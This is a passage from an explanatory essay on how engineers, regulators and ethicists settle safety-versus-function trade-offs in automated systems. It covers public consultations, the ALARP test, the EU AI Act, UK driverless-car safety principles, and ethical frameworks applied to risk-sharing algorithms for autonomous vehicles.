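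A later paper, *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024), compares five ways of settling such conflicts. The crudest is to put one value ahead of the others. A more elaborate method scores each design on several values, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one braking system scores 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for comfort, and another scores 0.7 and 0.9. If both values have a weight of 0.5, the second system has the higher total, 0.8 to 0.7. If safety has a weight of 0.75 and comfort 0.25, the first does, 0.80 to 0.75. Someone has to choose the weights, and the paper acknowledges that this can be subjective.

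No single method suits every organisation, so the paper recommends a procedure of looking for conflicts early, ranking or weighting the values, and writing down each decision with its reasons. The ACAS X engineers had done most of this a decade earlier.

### How the public's priorities differ

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) put the same questions to a sample of 743 people matched to the US census, 755 online crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. After removing those who failed more than one attention check, they analysed answers from 516, 607 and 140 people. Each person chose the five most important of 12 values, rated several values in settings such as a medical clinic, and then said which of two conflicting values should come first.

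Among the general public, 76% put safety in their top five values, more than chose any other. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. They also rated most of the values as less important.

The survey gives only weak support for the view that designers left to themselves will build machines the public considers too dangerous. Jakesch and colleagues recruited 156 of the 175 practitioners through Twitter, and the practitioners were twice as likely as the public to lean liberal, which explained about a quarter of the gap between the two groups' views of fairness. A braking threshold also depends on how much people value safety relative to performance. Practitioners gave less priority than the public to both, and no question asked anyone to choose between them. When safety conflicted with autonomy or transparency,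 all three groups put safety first.

Averages can also hide disagreement within the public. Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021), in *AI-Ethics by Design*, asked Germans to rate versions of an AI system for detecting tax fraud that each respected some ethical principles more than others. On average, the 1,099 respondents gave the seven principles about equal weight. But the researchers also found groups with clearly different preferences, so a system built for the average respondent might please few of them. They had excluded 104 people who rated every version the same, so the wider public may care less about these differences than the results suggest.

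In more recent British research, the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, members of the public discussed how safe driverless cars should be. The department's consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises the findings from six workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported holding the cars to the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver, and were more accepting once they understood that the average driver doesn't meet this standard. In a separate survey by DG Cities, many people did not treat safety as a priority, although a standard above "careful and competent" could have significantly increased their support. People's answers evidently depend on how well someone explains the choice to them, which is a reason to prefer workshops to a quick poll.

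### Ways of consulting people

*Value sensitive design*, a method that the researcher Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, is meant to bring other people's priorities into a design while it can still change. Designers work out who a system will affect and which values are at stake, question or observe those people, and study how technical choices help or harm what they care about. The method covers *indirect stakeholders*, people a system affects even though they never use it. For a car that brakes at blurred shapes, these include the pedestrian at the kerb and the driver behind.

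In 2021 the engineers' association IEEE formalised a similar approach in the standard IEEE 7000. A project team identifies stakeholders, finds out what they value, ranks those values and turns them into requirements that engineers can test, keeping a record throughout. Neither method determines which value should take priority. Two companies could both follow IEEE 7000 conscientiously and set their braking thresholds at 0.1% and 1%, though each would have a record of its reasons.

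Regulators more often publish a draft and invite comments. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes this a legal duty for the safety principles that will govern driverless cars. The transport secretary must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and road safety, but can choose which ones. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the principles.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on the company's own rules. The two sets shared about half their ideas, but the public's rules put more emphasis on impartiality. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in tests and did about as well as the other at language and maths. Comparing the two models gives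 unusually direct evidence that consultation can change how a system behaves. However, tests of social bias reveal little about how a chatbot will treat someone in danger.

### Whether consultation changes the balance

The British consultation on driverless cars left a good record of what people asked for and what they got. The Department for Transport called for evidence between June and September 2025 and published its draft principles on 17 June 2026. Respondents had described careful driving as behaviour such as anticipating hazards and communicating with other road users, and the department based most of its ten principles on these descriptions. It also kept a principle on fairness between groups of road users, which respondents had largely supported.

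Some respondents wanted a standard higher than "careful and competent", and one wanted a numerical target. The department rejected both. Consultation therefore influenced which kinds of behaviour the principles cover, but the overall level of safety stayed as the previous government had proposed. When that government consulted on the level, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

The other cases are broadly similar. Pilots' complaints about reversed commands influenced the tuning of ACAS X, and users of patient-built insulin systems got better control after meals. In both cases people objected to something specific that engineers could fix. Carmakers who wanted a less demanding braking rule failed to get one in 2024, and NHTSA reopened the question only after disappointing test results. These examples are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that consultation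 is more useful for finding faults in a design than for changing how much safety its owners aim for.

Critics often object that industry dominates consultations. The department received 80 responses to its call for evidence, 65 of them from organisations, according to a companion document with the same main title, *Automated vehicles* (2026).

| Type of organisation | Responses |
|---|---|
| Road safety and road user groups | 11 |
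| Research, consultancy and professional bodies | 10 |
| Insurers | 9 |
| Vehicle makers and technology developers | 7 |
| Trade bodies | 7 |
| Vehicle operators | 4 |
| Disability groups | 0 |
| Universities | 0 |
| All others | 17 |

Industry's arguments were influential, although companies did not overwhelm the exercise. They said that nobody had defined or could measure a higher standard, and that it would go beyond international rules. The department gave much the same reasons for rejecting one. The companies may well have been right, but a regulator relies on them for much of the technical knowledge it would need to find out.

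The absence of bystanders is a more serious problem. No disability group replied to the call for evidence, although a blind pedestrian has a lot at stake in how a driverless car behaves at a crossing. The call had 39 questions, which is too many for a small charity to answer easily. The workshops partly made up for this, because they reached people who would never have sent in a written response. A regulator could go further and pay groups that represent bystanders to take part.

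Consultation can also come too late. One CSIRO interviewee said developers often can't go back and run things again with different assumptions. Starting earlier helps, but people find it hard to judge a design that doesn't do anything yet. The ACAS X experts could object to ten reversed commands in 21 seconds only because a first version had produced them. It would make sense to consult twice, once before the design is fixed, about which harms matter, and again when the first test results show how often each harm happens.

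### As low as reasonably practicable

A regulator also needs a test for when a system is safe enough. Employers in Britain must reduce risks to *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, takes its definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The employer may omit a safety measure only if that money, time or trouble would be in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

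An ordinary cost-benefit test requires a measure if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Gross disproportion requires more, because the measure is compulsory unless

$$\text{cost} > D \times \text{benefit},$$

where $D$, the *disproportion factor*, is greater than 1.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Removing that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. HSE thinks the company is unlikely to have to spend more than 10 times that amount, so the limit might be about £93,000. The example values preventing a death at £1,336,800, while HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives £2,264,000. If the values for injuries had risen by the same proportion, the limit today would be about £157,000.

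HSE also lets a company count lost production as a cost if a safety measure slows the work, so the test applies directly to conflicts between function and safety. For example, slowing a robot arm might remove a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of killing a worker but cost £500 a year in lost output.

| Disproportion factor | Most the employer must give up each year | Must the employer slow the robot? |
|---|---|---|
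| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit test) | £113 | No |
| 3 | £340 | No |
| 10 | £1,132 | Yes |

The answer depends on the factor, which no law sets. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE reports that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and that HSE has no formula of its own. Its nuclear inspectors start from factors that HSE gave a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Another HSE page quotes a judge's reasoning that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

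The same approach would lower the threshold for braking. If designers think missing a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, a factor of 10 raises that to 1,000 times, and the threshold falls from about 1% to about 0.1%. This makes sense when a needless stop only delays a passenger. When it might injure the driver behind, both errors are dangerous, and applying the factor to only one of them would favour the pedestrian over the driver.

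HSE does not let companies use these sums to argue against established good practice. If inspectors treat the ISO force limits as good practice, an employer could not justify running a robot faster by showing that the lost output was worth more than the workers' pain. HSE also warns that some inputs to the sums could be wrong by a factor of three or more. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the safety trade magazine SHP, criticises their legal basis because *Edwards* was a personal injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the 1974 Act that HSE enforces.

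### Medical devices, high-risk AI and machinery

For medical devices, the international standard ISO 14971 compares risk with medical benefit instead of cost. The manufacturer decides in advance which risks it will accept. If a risk is still too high and further protection is not practicable, the manufacturer may go ahead only if the benefits of using the device outweigh it. This suits an insulin pump, because the same person gets the benefit and bears the risk. But the standard does not specify how much weight to give each, such as whether an hour of low blood sugar is six times as bad as an hour of high blood sugar. The manufacturer has to judge that, and a regulator such as the FDA has to decide whether it agrees.

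Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Taken literally, the first requirement would leave little room for useful machines, because a robot is safest when switched off. The second lets the provider keep some risk in return for a system that does its job, but the article doesn't specify how much, or who judges. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management process. It must also test the system against thresholds defined beforehand, which should at least force it to write them down.

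These duties do not apply yet. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The law moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the EU wanted the necessary technical standards in place first. Companies evidently found it hard to prepare for a duty to make risk "acceptable" without a standard that gave the details.

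The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, requires manufacturers first to design dangers out as far as possible, then to guard against those that remain, and finally to warn users about any remaining risk. A warning therefore can't replace a guard that the manufacturer could have fitted. It is hard to decide how much function a manufacturer must give up at the first step. For example, whether it is "possible" to put a humanoid robot on a wheeled base depends on whether the buyer needs it to climb stairs.

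### The careful and competent driver

Section 2 of Britain's 2024 Act on driverless cars, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), sets two aims: the cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer with them than without them. The June 2026 draft sets the standard at "equivalent" to those drivers, the lowest level the Act allows.

That is still a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose that one driver in ten is impaired or distracted at any time and crashes five times as often as the rest. The average crash rate is then 1.4 times that of a careful driver. A driverless car that only matched the average would crash 40% more often than a careful driver, while one that matched the careful driver would crash 29% less often than the average. (These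 figures are invented, but the direction would be the same with real ones.)

The Department for Transport defends its choice partly by arguing that a higher standard would delay cars that could already be saving lives. The argument is reasonable if the cars that pass are safer than today's drivers. The department's main evidence is Waymo's crash record in the United States, and it accepts that other companies' cars, or cars on British roads, may do worse.

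It rejected a numerical target because British trials are too small to show whether a car has met one. Assessors will instead look for careful and competent behaviour, and the agency that runs Britain's driving tests has already adapted its examiners' framework to do this. The standard can therefore be used before a car has driven billions of miles, but it does not settle the central trade-off. Respondents described careful driving as both smooth, without harsh braking, and quick to react to hazards. A car that detects a blurred shape at the kerb may not be able to do both, and the standard does not specify how likely a hazard must be before a careful driver would brake.

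Comparing a car with a single good driver can also miss dangers that no single driver poses. During San Francisco's power cut, hundreds of Waymo cars ran into trouble for the same reason at the same time. The draft partly addresses this by requiring cars to interact safely with the emergency services and ministers to report on the whole fleet every year. Under another principle, companies should avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group of road users. A company could not simply offset extra danger to cyclists against greater safety for passengers, although someone will have to decide what counts as disproportionate.

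The standard is not yet final. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the statement is due to go before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport technology body ITS UK, supports the draft. The government plans to finish the detailed regulations by the second half of 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. A draft UN regulation uses almost the same standard and would take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it.

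### Fixed limits, general duties and recalls

These legal tests all impose general duties, and each company must work out what they require in its own case. The alternative is a fixed limit, such as ISO's maximum force on a worker's hand or NHTSA's rule that a car must not touch the test dummy. With a fixed limit, a committee or regulator makes the value judgement instead of the company, and must make it before anyone is hurt. Everyone can read the limit, so outsiders can find mistakes in it, as Zanella and colleagues did with the formula for trapped hands. But limits go out of date. For example, TCAS II still blocks commands near the ground because of a problem that newer transponders have largely solved.

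A general duty adapts to new technology more easily. Suppose a sensor would prevent £500 worth of harm and the disproportion factor is 10. An employer need not buy it at £6,000 but must once the price falls below £5,000, and nobody has to change the rule. The weakness is that the company makes the first judgement, usually in private, and a regulator may not examine it until something goes wrong. Uber's one-second delay would probably have been hard to defend under a test of gross disproportion, but nobody outside the company knew about it.

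Recalls draw on evidence from real use, which no test before sale can fully provide. Software has made repairs faster. Waymo said it had finished its first fix for school bus violations in November 2025, about three weeks before it filed the recall. However, recalls start only after a fault appears on the road, and the violations continued after that fix.

Fixed limits work best where the harm is easy to measure and the technology changes slowly, as with the force of a robot arm. General duties suit systems that change quickly or work in many settings, if companies must show their reasoning to a regulator before launch. HSE already combines the two. It treats established good practice as a minimum and requires companies to do more unless the burden would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

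It is too early to set many fixed limits on chatbots beyond a ban on giving suicidal people a method, because clinicians disagree about so much else. A regulator could start by requiring companies to publish how often their chatbots miss someone in danger and how often they intervene needlessly. Those figures would give the regulator a basis for a limit and the people affected something specific to object to.

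## The ethical frameworks used to justify the choices

Even when the law requires a company to reduce risk to an acceptable level, someone still has to decide how much one person's injury counts against another's injury or delay. Ethical frameworks give reasons for that decision. They often agree, but they can support different choices.

A driverless car with one passenger has to get past a pedestrian on a narrow road. It can choose between three manoeuvres, which give the two people different chances of suffering the same injury.

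| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian's risk | Passenger's risk | Total | Higher of the two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

Designers who agree on every number in the table could still choose different options. One who wants the fewest injuries should choose A, which has the lowest total. One who wants to protect whoever is in most danger should choose B, and one who wants both people to face the same risk should choose C.

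### Adding up costs and benefits

In cost–benefit reasoning, a designer adds up the expected harms and benefits to everyone and chooses the option with the best total. Over 1,000 encounters, option A would cause about 11 injuries, B 12 and C 16. The ACAS X engineers reasoned this way when they treated an alert as one hundredth as bad as a near collision, and so did NHTSA when it compared lives saved with the cost of software.

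Under A, however, the pedestrian faces ten times the passenger's risk, although only the passenger gets a ride. Defenders of A can reply that the same people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians. Someone who is equally often in each role in these encounters has an average risk of 0.55% under A, 0.6% under B and 0.8% under C, so A is in that person's interest.

This reply does not work for people who mostly walk. Anyone who is the pedestrian in more than about 57% of their encounters is safer under B, and that probably includes most children and people who can't afford taxis. A designer could give extra weight to injuries to bystanders, but would have to choose the weight for reasons outside cost–benefit analysis.

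### Limits on what may be done to a person

A tradition associated with the philosopher Immanuel Kant holds that nobody may do certain things to a person, however much others would gain. A designer who accepts this rules out some options before adding up gains and losses. NHTSA gave this kind of reason when it refused to let cars touch a pedestrian dummy even at walking pace.

Two official reports set limits for driverless cars. The first came from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Three years later, 14 experts advising the European Commission published their own recommendations, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. The German rules forbid

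- choosing whom to hit by age, sex, or physical or mental condition,
- sacrificing one person to save several others,
- sacrificing people who have no part in creating the traffic risk, and
- injuring a person to avoid damage to property or harm to animals.

The EU experts rule out

- accepting more physical harm in return for less congestion or pollution,
- making any category of road user, such as cyclists, less safe than they are with conventional driving, and
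- breaking a traffic rule for the sake of comfort or efficiency.

Bonnefon and colleagues apply their safety requirement to every new model and software update, not to the average across a company's cars. By that standard, Waymo could not use its good average record to excuse a release that made its cars more dangerous to children near school buses. The experts would let a car mount the kerb to make way for an emergency vehicle, but not cross a double yellow line just to save time. That seems too strict for a car stuck behind a delivery truck, because waiting may also break a rule. The experts also suggest that regulators consider changing some traffic rules for driverless cars, which would be a better solution in that case.

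A literal ban on endangering people would ban cars, since every journey puts someone at some risk. The Ethics Commission avoids this by distinguishing two cases. It forbids sacrificing a particular person in an emergency, but thinks that programming all cars in advance to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable if it reduces every road user's risk equally. It compares this programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers the risk for everyone.

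Choosing A over B would not meet the condition about equal measure, because A lowers the passenger's risk and raises the pedestrian's. The Commission also holds that a car's user has no duty to die for others, so it does not require the passenger to accept every risk, however large, for the pedestrian's sake. It could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many of them to save.

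Bonnefon and colleagues treat such dilemmas as an extreme case of ordinary risk management. In their view, a car has behaved acceptably if it followed the right principles throughout the lead-up to the crash and could not reasonably have avoided the dilemma. This is sensible because a car can seldom detect exactly when a collision becomes unavoidable. But the designer must still decide how the car should distribute risk in everyday driving.

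A limit can also be a maximum risk, much as ISO sets a maximum force for a robot's contact with a worker. A maximum of 0.9% for each person would exclude A, and 0.75% would leave only B. A maximum of 0.6% would exclude all three manoeuvres, so the designer also needs a rule for what to do when every option breaks the limit.

### Priority for the worst-off

Some philosophers, drawing on John Rawls's theory of justice, argue that a fair arrangement makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. By this standard, B is the fairest of the three manoeuvres. OpenAI's stricter rules for teenagers rest on a related idea, since teenagers may be less able to protect themselves.

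Bonnefon and colleagues recommend something similar for groups of road users. Regulators would compare each group's share of deaths and injuries with the time it spends on the road. If cyclists suffered disproportionately, carmakers might have to program their cars to slow down near them or leave them more space, as long as total harm to other groups did not rise above its present level. Bonnefon and colleagues see this as correcting an inequality that partly results from how people drive now, not as valuing a cyclist's safety more highly than a driver's.

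If the worst-off always come first, other people may have to give up a lot for very little benefit to the worst-off. Suppose a fourth manoeuvre gave both people a risk of 0.69%. Its highest risk is slightly lower than B's, so a strict rule would rank it above B, although the pedestrian's risk would fall by only 0.01 percentage points and the passenger's would rise by 0.19.

Giving the worst-off extra weight instead of absolute priority solves this problem. If the higher risk counts double, B scores 1.9 (twice 0.7, plus 0.5), compared with 2.07 for the fourth manoeuvre and 2.1 for A. B has the lowest score with any weight from about 1.3 to 19, so people who disagree widely about the weight could still agree on the manoeuvre.

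### Equal shares of risk

With C, neither person can complain that the car treated the other as more important. Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that many people prefer to treat everyone "equally" when surveys about unavoidable crashes offer a third option besides the two possible victims. They add that equal treatment can mean different things. For example, it could mean giving everyone's safety the same weight, which would favour A. None of the seven cases involved a design that aimed to give everyone the same risk.

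C is worse than B for both people. It raises the pedestrian's risk from 0.7% to 0.8% and the passenger's from 0.5% to 0.8%. All it achieves is equal risk. Philosophers call this the *levelling-down objection*: if equality is valuable in itself, then making some people worse off can count as an improvement even when it helps nobody.

Defenders of equality can reply that it is only one of several things that matter. C would then be better than B in one respect but worse overall, because total harm matters too. This is reasonable, but a designer who adopts it has to decide how much weight to give equality, and too much weight would again rank C above B.

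### Software that combines the principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned several of these principles into software that plans a car's path. They designed it to follow the EU experts' recommendations, and they also cite the German code's support for "balancing risks". At each step the planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each one poses to every road user, and chooses the path with the lowest penalty score.

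The risk to a person is the probability of a collision, $p$, multiplied by the expected harm, $H$:

$$R = p\,H, \qquad H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}.$$

Harm runs from 0 to 1. It depends on $\Delta v$, the change in the person's speed on impact, and on which part of the vehicle is hit. The formula's constants come from US crash data, with separate values for vehicle occupants and for pedestrians and cyclists. When two road users collide, each one's $\Delta v$ is their closing speed multiplied by the other's share of their combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by less than 0.5 m/s. The formula leaves out age and sex, in keeping with the German rules.

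The planner then combines four terms into one cost for risk:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R.$$

- $J_B$ is the average risk to all road users, which corresponds to cost–benefit reasoning.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which corresponds to equal sharing.
- $J_M$ is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, which is meant to protect the worst-off.
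- $J_R$ reduces the weight given to people who are themselves responsible for the danger.

The weights $w_B$, $w_E$ and $w_M$ determine how much each principle counts. Before applying them, the planner checks each path against a maximum acceptable risk. It considers paths above that maximum only if no better kind of path is available. It then ignores comfort and travel time and chooses paths only to reduce risk. Uber's test car did almost the opposite when it kept its limits on hard braking even though a crash was unavoidable.

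Unlike the rule that favours B, the term for the worst-off would treat A, B and C alike if the possible injury were the same in each, because it ignores probability. It could also make a car go out of its way to avoid a terrible crash that was extremely unlikely. Geisslinger and colleagues try to limit this by raising the harm to a power, which shrinks any value between 0 and 1. With a power of 3, for example, a harm of 0.5 counts as 0.125.

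The responsibility term is more troubling. It would let the planner give less weight to the safety of a pedestrian who broke a traffic rule, as Elaine Herzberg did by crossing away from a crosswalk. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that it would discourage people from stepping in front of driverless cars and counting on them to stop. They never let the weight fall to zero, and they assign some responsibility to motor vehicles just for being heavy. But they acknowledge that software can't easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life. The term also conflicts with the aim of protecting vulnerable people, since children are among those most likely to step out without looking.

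The levelling-down problem also appears in the formula. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their simulations. For manoeuvre B, the average risk is 0.6 and the difference is 0.2, which add up to 0.8. If the passenger's risk rises to 0.7% and the pedestrian's stays the same, the average becomes 0.7 and the difference disappears. The total falls to 0.7, which counts as an improvement although one person is worse off and nobody is better off. This can happen whenever equality has more than half the weight of average risk, but not when it has less.

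### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested three planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios: their own ethical planner, a "selfish" one that considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much lower risks than the selfish one did. The car's own risk was similar under both, so the equality term did not appear to have seriously endangered passengers.

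The evidence from simulated crashes was weaker. The ethical and selfish planners caused similar amounts of harm to pedestrians and cyclists, possibly because there were few crashes to compare. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term. Their university said the next step would be to test the software on the road in a research vehicle (TUM, 2023).

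In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used the principles of average risk, equality and greatest harm to train a simulated car by trial and error. The car earned rewards for making progress and driving smoothly, but had to keep its ethical cost below a cap. They tested it on 75 recordings of real traffic not used in training. The table gives average risk scores for the car trained with the strictest cap and for a version trained only on ordinary driving goals.

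| What the training considered | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving goals only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| The car's own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Even the selfish version was much safer for other people than the ordinary one, because avoiding a collision protects both sides. Considering everyone's risk also made the car itself safer, although the selfish version kept the car slightly safer under the loosest cap. Scores varied a lot between scenarios, so small differences mean little. Still, passengers' and pedestrians' interests seem to conflict less often in ordinary traffic than the three manoeuvres might suggest.

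Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that planners should also consider how predictable the car is to other people. When a car pulls in from another driver's blind spot, that driver doesn't know the move is safe, even if the car's planner has calculated that it is. In 683 simulated scenarios, the researchers compared a planner that considered only the car's risk with one that gave equal weight to the risk as other road users would see it. The second planner increased the car's risk by 7.5–8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4–22.3%.

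Considering others barely reduced the car's function, changing the average distance it covered by less than 2% in each type of scenario. When other drivers could easily predict its movements, the car could also merge into smaller gaps. A planner that considered only other people's risk did worst overall, because it put the car in so much danger. However, there is no good model of what other drivers expect a car to do, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set the level of uncertainty by hand.

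They criticise the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues for overlooking differences in how severe a crash is for each person and in what each person knows. The point about knowledge is fair, but the harm formula already accounts for differences in severity by giving a pedestrian a far larger change in speed than the car that hits them. They also mention a published criticism that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can oppose each other. The three manoeuvres show that the principles can conflict, which is why the planner needs weights. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a "social consensus", which nobody has yet reached.

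### Consent and autonomy

Another way to settle a trade-off is to let the people who bear the risk decide. Insulin pumps with an adjustable glucose target let users do this, and OpenAI's rules for adults are based on similar reasoning.

Consent can justify taking on a risk but not passing one to someone else. The passenger in the example could agree to a risk of 0.5% instead of 0.1% to make the pedestrian safer, but could not choose A on the pedestrian's behalf. If a taxi company let its customers set the balance, many would probably choose A, since Geisslinger and colleagues cite research showing that passengers have an incentive to prefer cars that protect them whatever the risk to others. Uber's operator had at least accepted a job in a test car, while Herzberg had not agreed to any of the risk.

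The Ethics Commission gives autonomy a lot of weight. It writes that there is "no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom" and accepts that people may make choices that are objectively unreasonable. In one of its examples, a care robot may lay out a patient's medicine but should not force the patient to take it. The same principle applies to an insulin pump that warns a user about a low target and then accepts the setting.

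Consent means little if people don't understand the risk or have no real alternative. A worker who objects to being bumped by a robot may fear losing the job, and a suicidal person's judgement may be impaired. Bonnefon and colleagues, who raise a similar problem about personal data, reject "take-it-or-leave-it" agreements and want standards that protect people without relying on consent alone. The same approach makes sense for physical risks. A regulator or manufacturer would set a minimum level of protection, and people could make their own choices above that minimum.

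### Principlism and Uber's delayed braking

*Principlism* is an approach from medical ethics, developed by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, that uses several principles at once. The four main ones are respect for autonomy, harm avoidance, doing good and justice. In 2024, Sanderson and colleagues compared principlism with four other ways of resolving trade-offs.

| Method | What designers do | Main weakness |
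|---|---|---|
| Dominant value | Put one value ahead of the rest | Leaves no room for balance |
| Risk reduction | Give up some of one value to prevent a failure, then add safeguards to limit the loss | The safeguards may not be good enough |
| Requirements engineering | Map how each possible design affects each value before building anything | The map can become very complicated |
| Ranking | Choose the design with the highest weighted score | The scores and weights can be subjective |
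| Principlism | Make the principles specific, then test any conflict against six conditions | The answers depend on the designers' judgement |

One example of risk reduction is a bank that collects pictures of customers' faces to prevent fraud, then adds security to protect the pictures. Uber reasoned the same way, but its safeguard, the operator, was not good enough.

Principlism has two steps. *Specification* turns a general principle into a rule for a particular kind of case. For a test car, harm avoidance might become "brake as hard as necessary when a collision is likely". That rule can still conflict with others, such as a rule against endangering the driver behind. *Balancing* then determines whether one rule may override another. Sanderson and colleagues list six conditions that any such decision must meet. The table applies them to Uber's decision to hold back braking, which overrode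 harm avoidance.

| Condition | Did Uber meet it? |
|---|---|
| There is a stronger justification for the value that takes priority | Partly. Needless braking could cause rear-end crashes, but a smoother ride is a much weaker reason |
| Overriding the principle has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose | Probably, because some false alarms would disappear within a second |
| No morally preferable alternative exists | No. Uber could have driven more slowly, used a closed track or waited until Volvo's braking system could run alongside its own |
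| The infringement is as small as possible | No. The delay applied however great the danger, and the car would not brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable |
| The designers minimise the harmful effects | No. Uber removed the second operator, rarely checked the remaining one and gave no alert when the delay began |
| The people affected receive impartial treatment | Doubtful. Pedestrians bore much of the risk and had no say |

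Uber clearly failed three of the conditions, regardless of exactly how much worse a death is than a needless stop. Even someone who rated a missed pedestrian as only 100 times worse than a false alarm should have objected to the lack of an alert, since adding one would have had almost no downside. Only the condition about a stronger justification requires comparing the two values directly, and principlism gives little help with that. Sanderson and colleagues note that one team might justify its choice by the total benefit and another by the benefit to the worst-off.

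### Whether principles can justify anything

If teams can choose their own justification, a company could decide what it wants to do and then find a principle to support it. Brent Mittelstadt gave reasons to take this risk seriously in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Medicine has shared goals, a long history of professional duties, established methods for putting principles into practice, and ways to hold doctors to account. In Sanderson and colleagues' summary of his argument, AI development has much less of this, so principles that work in a hospital may have little effect in a software company.

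The three manoeuvres partly support the criticism. A company that wanted to please its passengers could defend A by pointing to the lowest total, and a critic could defend B by pointing to the pedestrian, without either misusing the principles. But C is very hard to defend because B is better for both people, so only someone who valued equality above everything else would choose C.

Principlism rules out Uber's refusal to brake hard before an unavoidable crash. It also counts against TCAS II's block on all commands near the ground, at least where modern transponders have removed the original reason for it. It does not show whether the ACAS X engineers should have treated a near collision as 100 or 1,000 times as bad as an alert. Its conditions about alternatives and minimising harm exclude designs that could be improved in safety or performance without sacrificing the other, but choosing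 among the remaining designs still requires a value judgement.

Seger (2022) defends principlism, arguing that principles give developers a shared vocabulary and a starting point for discussion, and that over time they can change what a profession considers normal. They also force people to give reasons that others can check. If Uber had answered the six conditions in writing, it would have had to explain why the operator received no alert when the delay began. But Mittelstadt's point about accountability still applies. Uber could have filled in the table, approved its own answers and shown them to nobody, so someone outside the company needs to read the answers and have the power to reject them.
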